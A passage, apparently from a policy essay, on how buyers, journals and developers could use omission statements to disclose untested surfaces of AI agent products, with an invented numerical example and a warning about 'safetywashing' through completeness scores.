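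Buyers have more power than most standards bodies because they can refuse to pay, but at present they may favor vendors that disclose less. Suppose one vendor admits that three of its product's ten surfaces are untested, while a competitor leaves the form blank. A busy manager could easily see three problems with the first product and none with the second. Buyers can correct this by treating every blank as "not tested", which gives the first product three gaps and the second ten. They can also write the list of surfaces themselves and make the answers part of the contract, which gives the vendor a reason to check them. A large company could do this for its expense software, but a small one would probably have to rely on a list from an industry group.

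Publishers could apply a similar rule. Turner and colleagues recommend that journals ask authors to submit a completed checklist with their paper, and conferences could do the same for papers on agent benchmarks. The rule would apply to benchmark builders, but not to the company that sells the expense agent.

### Better reports and safer products

As an invented example, suppose these measures doubled the share of developers who report an untested login, from 30% to 60%. If half of their customers read the entry, and a fifth of those readers restrict the agent or demand a test, the share of all customers who are better protected rises from 3% to 6%. A large improvement in reporting can produce a much smaller one in safety, because only some customers read the entry and only some of those act on it.

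Some of the benefit might not depend on customers. A developer who has to write "password reset: not tested" may decide to test it first, and one who expects to have to report it may include the test in the plan. In medicine, too, it is uncertain whether better reporting improves the trials themselves. The CONSORT review measured how well trials described allocation concealment, not how many trials used it. The 2025 statement notes that incomplete reports may be associated with biased estimates of a treatment's effect. But that could be because careless researchers both run and describe their trials badly, in which case a fuller description wouldn't fix the trial.

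Better reporting could do harm if people mistake it for better testing. Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as evidence that the evaluation was good. For example, an omission statement for the expense agent could be 100% complete with every row marked "absent". Developers who advertise a completeness score should also have to state how many rows are marked "absent".

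A more direct measure would track the entries in omission statements over time. Each entry has a date and a version, so researchers could count how many surfaces marked "absent" in one release were properly tested by the next, and how many flaws those tests found. They could compare the results with those for similar products whose developers published no statement. If the same surfaces stayed "absent" release after release, the statements would be accurate but would not have made the products safer.
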